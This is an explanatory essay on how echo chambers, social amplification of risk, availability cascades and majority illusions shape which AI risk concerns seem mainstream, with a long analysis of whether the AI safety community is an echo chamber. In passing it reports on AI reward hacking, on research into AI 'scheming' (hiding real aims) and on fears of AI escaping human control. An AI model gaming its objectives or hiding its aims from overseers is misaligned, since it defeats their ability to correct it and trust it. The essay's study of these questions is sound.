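# Echo chambers and the amplification of AI risk concerns: how to tell widely shared worries from niche ones

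## What are echo chambers and amplification, and what makes an AI risk concern mainstream?

An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outside sources, so they discount contrary evidence before weighing it. Amplification is any process that gives a claim more visibility than it would get from the number of people who independently hold it. Both ideas come from research on politics, media and industrial hazards, and now appear in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), which range from chatbot-assisted fraud to human extinction.

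Two communities do much of the arguing about AI risk. The AI safety community consists of researchers, forums, charities and donors trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The AI ethics community consists of researchers and campaigners who focus on the harms AI already causes and the power of AI companies. Other commentators think both communities overstate the danger. All of these groups are small compared with the general public, and some are loud. How often a risk comes up in the news or on social media is therefore a poor guide to how many people worry about it, and whether the worry is correct is a separate question.

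### Echo chambers, epistemic bubbles and filter bubbles

In everyday speech, "echo chamber" can mean almost any group of like-minded people. Researchers also use the term inconsistently. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) cites systematic reviews of studies that define it so differently that their results sometimes can't be compared. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposed clearer terms that distinguish between outside voices being missing and being distrusted.

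An epistemic bubble is a group that doesn't hear outside views because its sources don't include them. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) A bubble can form without anyone intending it. Nguyen imagines someone who gets the news from a circle of professors of aesthetics, who are clever and reliable but absorbed in opera, ballet and avant-garde art. That person would know about every new show in New York but might not notice the country sliding into fascism.

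Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices, but they have a reason to dismiss them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, because the group praises its own members and calls everyone else unreliable or dishonest. Members must also share some core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. Nguyen takes the idea from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh's constant attacks on the "mainstream media" gave listeners a reason to reject rival accounts before hearing them.

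The distinction matters because new information can correct the beliefs of people in a bubble but may strengthen those of people in an echo chamber. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring in a pizza restaurant. One believer went in with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where he had picked up the theory concluded that he was a paid actor. Because they already expected the conspirators to stage a denial, they took the incident as confirmation of the theory.

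The distinction between bubbles and echo chambers also affects what counts as evidence. Several studies of media habits found that people read across the political divide, and concluded that worries about echo chambers were overblown. Nguyen objects that such data count only against bubbles, since a person can read the other side every day and believe none of it. To test for an echo chamber, researchers have to look at how members respond to outside evidence.

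A filter bubble is a narrower concept than either. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term. In an interview with The Marginalian, *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described it as the personal universe of information that automated filters build around each user. A Google engineer had told him that the company tracked 57 signals about a user, even one who had not logged in. Nguyen classes filter bubbles as a kind of epistemic bubble in which a ranking system omits information. People can produce the same result without software by moving to a neighbourhood full of people like themselves.

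Bubbles also inflate confidence. Agreement is normally a good reason to be surer of something, but only if it adds information. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's image of a reader who goes through several copies of the same newspaper and grows more certain with each one. Ten people who repeat one forecaster's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, or one critic's dismissal of it, add about as little information as the extra copies do. But their agreement carries some weight if they had good grounds for choosing whom to trust, as most scientists do when they defer to climate specialists.

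Scholars disagree about whether belonging to such a group is always a fault. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to regard most people around them as corrupt and untrustworthy. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that bubbles and echo chambers are inherently bad for knowledge, and that anyone inside one should try to get out. Even if that is correct, a closed group can hold a true belief. Showing that a community is an echo chamber would make its agreement weaker evidence, but it would not refute anything the community believes.

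### How a warning grows or fades

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause great alarm, while others that are well documented to kill people cause little. Their framework borrows from communications theory. A signal from an accident or a report passes through a series of "stations": the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station takes in only part of the signal, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends on a new message, which may be stronger or weaker.

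Society's response then has effects of its own. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, public worry cut worldwide consumption of the cheese by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. This affected even rival French producers, who had at first thought themselves lucky. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed nobody through radiation, yet it led to stricter regulation and lasting opposition to the whole industry. Effects like these can set off a new round of signals.

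Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that can strengthen a signal: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. When experts disagree in public, people tend to conclude that nobody understands the hazard, so a rebuttal meant to calm alarm may spread it. People also draw conclusions from some events that go beyond the direct consequences. When an official resigns "in conscience", for example, the public may infer that managers are hiding something. Jacob Coxon's AI resignation post, the spread of which Fortune (2026) examined, is an event of this type.

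Signals can also weaken. Kasperson and colleagues use "amplification" for changes in both directions and "attenuation" for weakening alone. Their examples of attenuated risks are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which were serious but drew relatively little public interest at the time. Some attenuation is unavoidable, since nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard, but low public concern doesn't prove that something is safe.

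*Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially shaped the social and economic damage, but also that amplification varied systematically with features of the risks themselves. Strong public alarm can therefore partly reflect the risk itself. Amplification can also happen without journalists. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial subject along a chain, and the sense of risk grew on the way. In more recent work, *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) counts the platform X itself as one of the framework's amplification stations. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) reports that users posting about AI chatbots made the danger seem larger by repeating worries and linking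 one to the next.

Kasperson and colleagues also deny that there is any "true" risk to compare with a socially "distorted" one, which is harder to accept than the rest of their paper. They may be right about how people experience risk, but the amplification mechanism does not depend on this claim. Whether an AI system will one day escape human control is a question of fact, however many people and organizations have relayed the warning.

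### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more specific way for a claim to spread, which they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a cascade, each person who voices a belief makes it easier to call to mind, so it seems more plausible to the next person, who voices it in turn. This can happen whether or not the belief is true.

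Concerns spread partly because people treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein imagine that Ames says a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames seems to. Cotton would otherwise have dismissed the idea, but accepts it because two people now hold it. Douglas sees three worried people and joins them, and Entin reasons that so many friends cannot all be wrong. Five people now believe the dump is dangerous, and at most one of them has looked into the matter. The other four still acted sensibly, since people have good reason to rely on others when checking is difficult.

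The other part is reputational. People say what will win approval, or keep quiet to avoid blame, whatever they privately think. An AI researcher might hesitate to call catastrophe unlikely if all their colleagues expect it, or to admit being frightened if their department laughs at such talk. In both cases, an observer who counted public statements would overestimate the agreement.

Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump. From 1978, press reports and a determined residents' campaign led to the relocation of hundreds of families and, in 1980, to a federal clean-up law with a budget of $1.6 billion over five years. Anyone who questioned the early health data risked fierce criticism. Writing in 1999, Kuran and Sunstein judged that nobody had proved a significant danger to residents. The case shows how alarm in a cascade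 can grow beyond what the evidence supports, although their judgment about the chemicals depends on the quality of the studies they had.

Kuran and Sunstein did not think that all cascades mislead. Campaigners can use one to get people to speak up about a harm they have kept quiet about. For example, if complaining about other people's cigarette smoke seems prissy, those it harms will put up with it until somebody makes the complaint respectable. A cascade can also hide a real danger, because as one view becomes easy to voice, people stop voicing competing views. Cascades can also stay local. A small community may adopt a belief this way that the rest of society ignores, and Kuran and Sunstein allowed that the community may be closer to the truth.

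### Five kinds of AI risk concern

People have several different worries about AI, so it makes little sense to ask how many share "the" worry. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They found that writers used the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, could mean a chatbot leaking personal data or a government spying on its citizens. Five broader categories are enough for comparing public attention with public opinion.

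| Kind of concern | What people fear | Related subdomains in Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them; at worst, humanity dies out or permanently loses its power | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities |
| Deliberate misuse | People use AI for cyberattacks or to build weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
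| Jobs and economic power | AI replaces or degrades work, and wealth and power collect in a few hands | Inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort; power centralisation |
| False information and fraud | AI produces falsehoods, propaganda, fake images and scams | False information; loss of shared reality; disinformation; fraud and scams |
| Discrimination and surveillance | AI treats groups unfairly, exposes private data or helps others to watch people | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance; loss of privacy; surveillance |

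The borders between the five categories are partly a matter of convenience. Fraud is also deliberate misuse, but it is grouped with false information because both work by deceiving people. Some concerns fall outside the five categories, including environmental damage, emotional dependence on chatbots and the welfare of AI systems. Only 3% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed included AI welfare.

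Expert lists of AI risks can't replace asking people what worries them, because what goes into a list depends on its purpose. The average framework in that review covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capability, and so dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had addressed as subjects. Anyone who counted mentions across the two editions would mistake this change in scope for a collapse in concern about bias.

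The five kinds also differ in how people learn about them. A person may lose money to a voice-cloning scam or lose work to a chatbot, but nobody has experienced human extinction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for catastrophic and existential risks as coming mainly from capability tests and expert assessments. Opinion about extinction therefore depends almost entirely on what other people say, which leaves it more exposed to both amplification and attenuation.

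### Three ways to measure "mainstream"

A newspaper that calls an AI worry mainstream could mean that it ranks high on any of three measures. Prompted agreement is the share of people who say yes when asked in a survey whether a named risk worries them. Unprompted mention is the share who name the risk themselves in answer to an open question. Priority is where the concern ranks when people must choose among several.

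A hypothetical survey of 1,000 adults shows how far the three can diverge. The interviewer first asks, "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" and records the answers. The interviewer then reads out the five kinds of concern and asks about each, "Does this worry you?" Finally, people pick the one the government should deal with first. The open question has to come first because hearing the list would suggest answers.

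| Concern (invented figures) | Prompted agreement | Unprompted mention | Chosen as first priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | 62% | 6% | 8% |
| Deliberate misuse | 70% | 9% | 17% |
| Jobs and economic power | 68% | 34% | 33% |
| False information and fraud | 76% | 26% | 29% |
| Discrimination and surveillance | 55% | 11% | 13% |

A headline writer could accurately report from the first row that most people fear losing control of AI, that hardly anyone brings it up, or that it comes last among AI worries.

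Prompted agreement runs high partly because saying yes takes no effort and the question itself brings the risk to mind. People also adjust their answers to their audience. Kuran and Sunstein cite research in which Black Americans answered questions about the police differently depending on what race they thought the interviewer was. Unprompted mention, by contrast, misses worries that are real but seldom come to mind. It also depends on what people are thinking about at the time, so a week of heavy news coverage could raise it without changing anyone's settled view.

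The priority people give a concern comes closest to showing how much it matters to them. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish between how many people seem to share a consensus (its width) and how strongly they hold it (its depth). A yes-or-no question measures only width. Campaigners have seen this difference in practice. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy and policy groups, conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation.

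A risk can get a low priority score even when people fear it. Someone who fears extinction may reasonably choose jobs as the higher priority because they think extinction is far worse but less likely, further off, or beyond any government's power to prevent. The score also depends on what else is on the list. A worry that tops a list of AI risks may rank low once housing and health care are included.

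A writer has to apply the same measure to every row. If fear of extinction is niche because 6% mention it unprompted, then much the same is true of cyberattacks and weapons, at 9%, and of discrimination and surveillance, at 11%. Calling fear of extinction mainstream at 62% means calling all five concerns mainstream, since even the lowest is at 55%.

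## Is the AI safety community an echo chamber?

Critics of the AI safety community often call it an echo chamber, and some of its members say much the same. Under Nguyen's distinction, the charge is true only if members distrust outsiders, not if they merely don't hear them. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that the community is insular, but they have barely studied whether its members distrust outsiders, and the little evidence on that is mixed.

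### From mailing lists to a research field

Worry about machines escaping human control is older than any AI safety organisation. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could dominate people. A lasting community formed only in the 1990s and early 2000s, when a few enthusiasts for future technology discussed superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with bringing them into the field.

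In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking. It became the main meeting place for people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, grew alongside it. Its members at first focused on causes such as malaria nets and deworming, but many came to rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity, especially after the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

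The worry began to gain acceptance in computer science in 2016, when Stuart Russell founded a research centre to study it at the University of California, Berkeley. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the technical research agenda to a 2016 paper that turned philosophical fears into five practical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

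Some of the distrust between the AI safety community and academia came from academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics still regarded the community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Members of the community had little prospect of university posts or government grants, and built their own forums, training programmes and non-profits with money from sympathetic donors. A group that outsiders ignore will end up talking mostly to itself, even if it doesn't intend to.

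### How closed is the community?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call the AI safety community an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what they learned there, and keeps reading the forums for ideas about safety.

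Much of this would describe any profession. Medical students, for example, also pick up values along with methods, then go to work among people who share both. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so their work doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than those communities.

Transformer, whose main funder also pays for a good deal of AI safety research, reports more specific signs of an echo chamber. The field clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often work, live and socialise with one another. Many publish online and skip peer review, which they find too slow. Researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, even if they work in alignment professionally. On LessWrong, moderators check each newcomer's first contribution, and votes from users with a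 good record count for more. These rules keep out careless writing but give established members extra influence over what others read.

Links are a rough guide to what people read. In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) ranked the AI-related websites that writers linked to on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, Twitter and Substack. OpenAI's site came first. About half of the top 30 sites belong to AI safety organisations or writers close to them, and eight belong to AI companies. No AI ethics organisation made the list. The choice of sources partly explains this, since two of the four were the community's own forums, and the search for Twitter accounts began with about 50 that Brooks had picked by hand. People also link to things they dislike, and many of the links to OpenAI may come from its critics.

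Firmer numbers come from Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship, which used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one field, and as mixed if it matched both, and they classified authors by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within safety or within ethics. A chain of up to five co-authors connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random.

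Other figures in the same paper make the split look less stark. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had matched keywords from both fields, which suggests that the fields are not closed off from each other. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from the ordinary structure of research networks, in which some authors have many co-authors.

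Co-authorship is also an indirect measure of whose ideas researchers encounter, because they can read and respect work by people they never write with. Citations might show this better, but Roytburg and Miller avoided them because they considered them a noisy signal of influence. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety research appears.

The AI safety and AI ethics literatures seem to be growing more alike. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, then measured how close the lists were. The average similarity rose over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper. Both fields now study opaque models, unreliable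 benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the convergence may come from AI writing tools that make papers sound the same.

People can also arrive at the same topics without reading each other. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The researchers say these newcomers pay so little attention to mainstream academic venues that they keep rediscovering existing methods.

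### Do members distrust outsiders?

So far the evidence points to a bubble. To show that the community is an echo chamber, researchers would need evidence that members discount good arguments because of who makes them. They could, for example, give members the same sceptical essay, attributed to either a respected colleague or an outside critic, and compare how convincing each group found it. None of these studies did that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately did not study the communities themselves, because that would require anthropological or sociological research.

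The reasons members give for avoiding academic venues sound more like a bubble than an echo chamber. When Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish there, a common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. None of these answers implies that academic reviewers are dishonest or incompetent. But one effective altruist complained on the movement's forum that members give too much weight to one another's opinions and seldom engage seriously with unaffiliated experts. That is closer to the echo chamber Nguyen describes, although it is only one person's accusation.

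In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined whether the academic literature neglects opposing arguments. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 papers mainly about existential risk from AI. Many of these papers treated AI as something that would grow more capable by itself, and hardly any discussed the chips, money and politics it depends on. Bareis and colleagues found the disregard for counterarguments "very salient".

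The sample Bareis and colleagues studied did include dissenters. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that forecasts of runaway AI progress leave out physical limits and diminishing returns to research. Another author called it "utter folly" to think that we owe anything to people a million years from now. But critics can publish in the same literature without believers taking them seriously, and the researchers don't count how many papers answered objections.

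The review is also weak evidence about the AI safety community itself. It excluded forum posts, where the community does much of its arguing, and included anyone who had published a relevant paper, whether or not they belonged to the community. It also sometimes confuses the camps, for example by crediting the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move the existential risk agenda into US policymaking, although he is one of its best-known opponents.

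The community's reactions to events are better evidence of whether it is an echo chamber. Researchers classified 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They separated "abstract" risk, such as a future superintelligence destroying humanity, from "tangible" risk, such as criminals using existing chatbots to write malicious software. The share of posts mainly about tangible risk rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. Many posts mixed the two, so the exact figures depend on where the classifier drew the line, but the share also rose under stricter methods. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk.

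This shows that forum users pay attention to the outside world, but it is a fairly easy test because ChatGPT didn't contradict what they already believed. If anything, it suggested that powerful AI was coming sooner than many had expected. A long stall in AI progress would have been a better test of how they treat unwelcome evidence.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found little sign that the two sides of the debate disagree about what AI can do today, as they probably would if they relied on separate sources of information. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks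 are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Podcast guests are unusually prominent and used to facing opponents, so ordinary forum users may differ from them. In about three quarters of cases, the language models also had to fill in a premise that the speaker never stated.

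### Group polarization and deference

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they often end up with more extreme views than they started with. Psychologists call this group polarization. One cause is that most of the arguments they hear support the side they already favour, so each member picks up new reasons for it. Another is that people want the group's approval, and shift when they discover that others hold its view more strongly. People who each think AI catastrophe fairly likely could talk themselves into thinking it very likely without learning anything about AI, and sceptics could become more sceptical in the same way.

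Some findings fit the idea of an echo chamber, but they also fit simpler explanations. *Existential risk from AI survey results* discusses a survey of 44 people in which MIRI staff gave much higher estimates of the risk than everyone else. Years of discussion at MIRI may have raised their estimates, or people who were already very worried may have been more likely to work there. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they joined and follow them over time.

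Self-selection can make a community look unanimous even if nobody changes their mind. A comment on *Survey of AI safety* points out that people who think human-level AI is far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend a "summit on existential security". A survey at such a summit will find agreement in part because people who disagree stayed away.

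A few views can also look like many when people defer, meaning that they adopt the answer of someone they trust. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they relied on most for forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers, themselves and Ajeya Cotra (then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy), each came up at least twice as often as any other.

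The 91 respondents volunteered, and people with their own forecasts may have been more willing to answer. The tally also misses indirect deference. A forum user who commented on the results said Cotra's dates had influenced even the views they considered their own, and suspected that some of the less popular names on the list also relied on the more popular ones.

A standard formula shows how much correlated errors matter. Suppose that *n* equally accurate people make a forecast, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. (If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated; if it is 1, they all make the same error.) The average of their forecasts is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With 100 people, that is about nine independent forecasts if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. These correlations are only illustrations, but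 they show why the shared opinion of many people can be no better evidence than a few independent opinions.

Deference also occurs in published papers. Bareis and colleagues found that several papers in their sample took a date for human-level AI from the same survey of researchers, which estimated a 50% chance by 2061. A reader who saw the date in several journals might wrongly count each appearance as independent evidence.

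Members of the community have criticised these habits. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to name the source of their date instead of just saying "median 2040", and suggests doing the same for "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A contributor to *Broad timelines*, another forum discussion, usually gives estimates close to what they would believe if they ignored other people's opinions, "to avoid deference cascades". The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety researchers for their own views rather than their colleagues', and what they thought the community's biggest mistakes were.

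Criticism doesn't remove the bias. In a paper that Transformer quotes, critics compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, to the attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They warn that a small, tight-knit group of researchers who already expect rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics take the risk seriously themselves, which is why they want better experiments.

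### Disagreement inside and support outside

The community disagrees about a great deal. Brooks and Dupuis had an AI system summarise the views of about 740 Twitter accounts and sort them into five groups, two of which belong to the safety side. One of these groups thinks that AI could be catastrophic but that good engineering and strong institutions can make it safe. The other thinks that building superintelligence will kill everyone by default, wants an immediate international halt, and accuses the first group of "safetywashing", or making dangerous work look responsible.

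Such quarrels don't settle whether the community is an echo chamber, since members of one can argue fiercely among themselves and still distrust outsiders. Engagement with real sceptics is better evidence that it isn't one. The essays on the future of AI that Brooks and Dupuis chose to analyse include *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues against expecting superintelligence to arrive suddenly. Koçak and colleagues describe a project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months in structured discussion.

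People who had learned to dismiss their opponents in advance would have had little reason to take part. But the two sides hardly moved closer. Either stubbornness or an honest disagreement about events decades away, which no evidence can settle yet, could explain that.

Some people who share the community's fear built their careers and reputations outside LessWrong and effective altruism. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 both signed a statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If this fear survived only because of a closed group's habits, people like them would have been less likely to adopt it.

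Hinton and Bengio's support isn't completely independent, because the AI safety community had been publishing its arguments for two decades by the time they voiced it. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, came to the opposite conclusion. These three examples show that informed outsiders take both positions, but surveys are needed to estimate how many researchers hold each one.

### The AI ethics community

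The AI ethics community looks nearly as insular by the same measures. Roytburg and Miller found that 68.2% of ethics researchers' co-authorship ties were with others in their field, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. Ethics researchers do have journals and conferences with formal peer review, but at a specialist conference many reviewers are likely to share the authors' outlook.

More has been published about distrust among AI safety's critics than about distrust on the safety side. Some critics object that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Someone could accept that objection and still weigh each safety argument on its merits. Other critics go further and give reasons to distrust the people making the arguments. As Bareis and colleagues recount, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace concern about existential risk to a group of ideologies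 they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Other writers regard the idea of uncontrollable AI as a political manoeuvre.

The editors of the journal issue that published Ahmed and colleagues' paper extend the suspicion to all of computer science. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power* quotes them as writing that what people can say in mainstream publications seems constrained by "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists".

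A reader who accepted these claims would have a reason to discount some outside research before reading it, which is one element of an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. But the claims may be partly true, and people are right to be wary of sources with a real conflict of interest. The AI ethics community would be an echo chamber only if its members kept dismissing safety arguments no matter how good they were, and nobody has measured whether they do.

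Each side has also attacked the other's motives or seriousness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call attempts to discredit the other camp "radical confrontation". Their examples are critics who accuse founding figures of AI safety of bad intentions, and safety advocates who dismiss ethics research as too minor to matter for humanity's future. They don't estimate how common this is on either side.

Hostility to AI safety is easier to find on Bluesky, a social network with many left-leaning users. Brooks and Dupuis found that posts there mostly ridiculed safety concerns and treated AI as hype. On Truth Social, which has a mostly right-wing audience, some users cited Yudkowsky and other safety writers in good faith. Many Bluesky users share the AI ethics community's anger at technology companies, but the two groups are not the same. Dupuis called the comparison "fairly low-effort and exploratory", and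 the language model that analysed the posts sometimes missed jokes and sarcasm.

### Supporters of faster development

The evidence is thinnest on people who want AI development to go faster. Brooks and Dupuis identified one group of accounts that wants to reach human-level AI quickly by building ever larger systems, and another that wants companies to release their models for anyone to use and modify. They found both by following connections from the same 50 or so hand-picked accounts that led them to the safety groups. The camps are therefore probably visible to one another on Twitter, but a person can follow an opponent just to mock them.

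Koçak and colleagues found that, within a given topic, optimists on the podcast used much the same mixture of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values as pessimists did. LeCun, for example, predicted that personal AI assistants would block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as spam filters block unwanted email. Opponents can examine that argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But LeCun is one prominent guest, and his way of arguing is weak evidence of what happens among the wider group of enthusiasts.

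Inside AI companies, bad news may be less likely to circulate. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said staff sometimes avoided projects because they doubted they would get permission to publish the results. If these accounts are right, optimists who rely on company research are missing some of the evidence against their view, which would put them in a bubble. Nobody has tested whether they would believe that evidence if they saw it, either.

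## How do platforms, newsrooms and chatbots select which AI risks people hear about?

A worry about AI goes through several stages before a stranger reads about it. Somebody posts it, a ranking system puts it in some people's feeds, a few of them share it, and a journalist may turn it into a story. Most posts disappear along the way. Even a slight preference for alarming posts at each stage can have a large effect, because the advantages multiply. For example, a hypothetical 20% advantage at each of these four stages would give an alarming post about twice the reach of a calm one (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07). Researchers have measured some of the real advantages, but mostly for political posts and general news, not AI.

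### Who posts and who responds

Most social media users mainly read. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,023 X users for 24 hours after they installed a browser extension. The participants viewed posts 31,536 times, and 149 of them, about 15%, made all of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers analysed. Some of the others may respond on other days. But responding takes less effort than writing a post, so the share of users who regularly write posts is probably even smaller.

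The active minority also affects what everyone else sees, because ranking systems learn from responses. In code the company published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8% of the responses in this sample, so a few people who enjoy arguing may have a lot of influence.

People who post often about AI risk aren't a random sample of the public either. Many belong to the communities described in the previous section, and some are influencers paid by campaigners or companies.

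### How five people can look like a majority

People judge how common an opinion is from the accounts they follow, which aren't typical. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, trace the problem to the "friendship paradox", in which most people have fewer friends than their friends do because popular people appear on so many friend lists. If popular people share a rare opinion, it can look common to almost everyone else.

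Suppose 100 people use a platform and only 5 of them expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Each of the other 95 follows all 5 of them, plus 4 people who don't hold the view. So 56% of the accounts each follower sees (5 of 9) belong to people who expect a catastrophe. Now suppose those 5 people post ten times a day and everyone else posts once. A follower's feed then contains 54 posts a day, and 50 of them, or 93%, come from the 5% of people who expect a catastrophe.

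The result depends on who holds the opinion. If five ordinary people held it instead, no ordinary user would see it held by a majority of the nine accounts they follow, since only four of those are ordinary. The arithmetic is the same for any opinion, so five popular accounts that dismissed all talk of catastrophe would make dismissal look like the consensus.

Lerman and colleagues also consider what happens if people copy what they see. In a standard model of how behaviour spreads, a person adopts something once more than half of their contacts have. In the example above, all 95 would adopt the view at once, making it the actual majority view. People rarely change their minds only because most of their contacts hold a different view, but many do treat other people's beliefs as evidence, as in Kuran and Sunstein's cascades.

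Real networks are less tidy than this example, but the effect can still be large. Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% had some trait. In the most unequal networks, where a few people had a huge number of connections, 60–80% of people could see the trait in most of their contacts. They also assigned a trait to 20% of the blogs in a real network of linked political blogs. When the best-connected blogs had it, up to 60–70% of blogs were linked mostly to blogs with the trait. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) describes a karate club with 34 members. If a particular eight members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 find it among at least half of their friends.

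In all these cases the researchers chose who had the trait. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) proves that if opinions are scattered at random, the chance that most people see a false majority falls towards zero as the network grows. The illusion therefore depends on popular people holding different opinions from everyone else. This seems likely for AI, since the people with the largest followings on the subject tend to be researchers, executives and campaigners with strong views. However, these studies didn't measure opinions about AI. They also used mutual ties, whereas on X a person can have a million followers and follow almost nobody back, which probably makes the imbalance worse.

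### What ranked feeds favour

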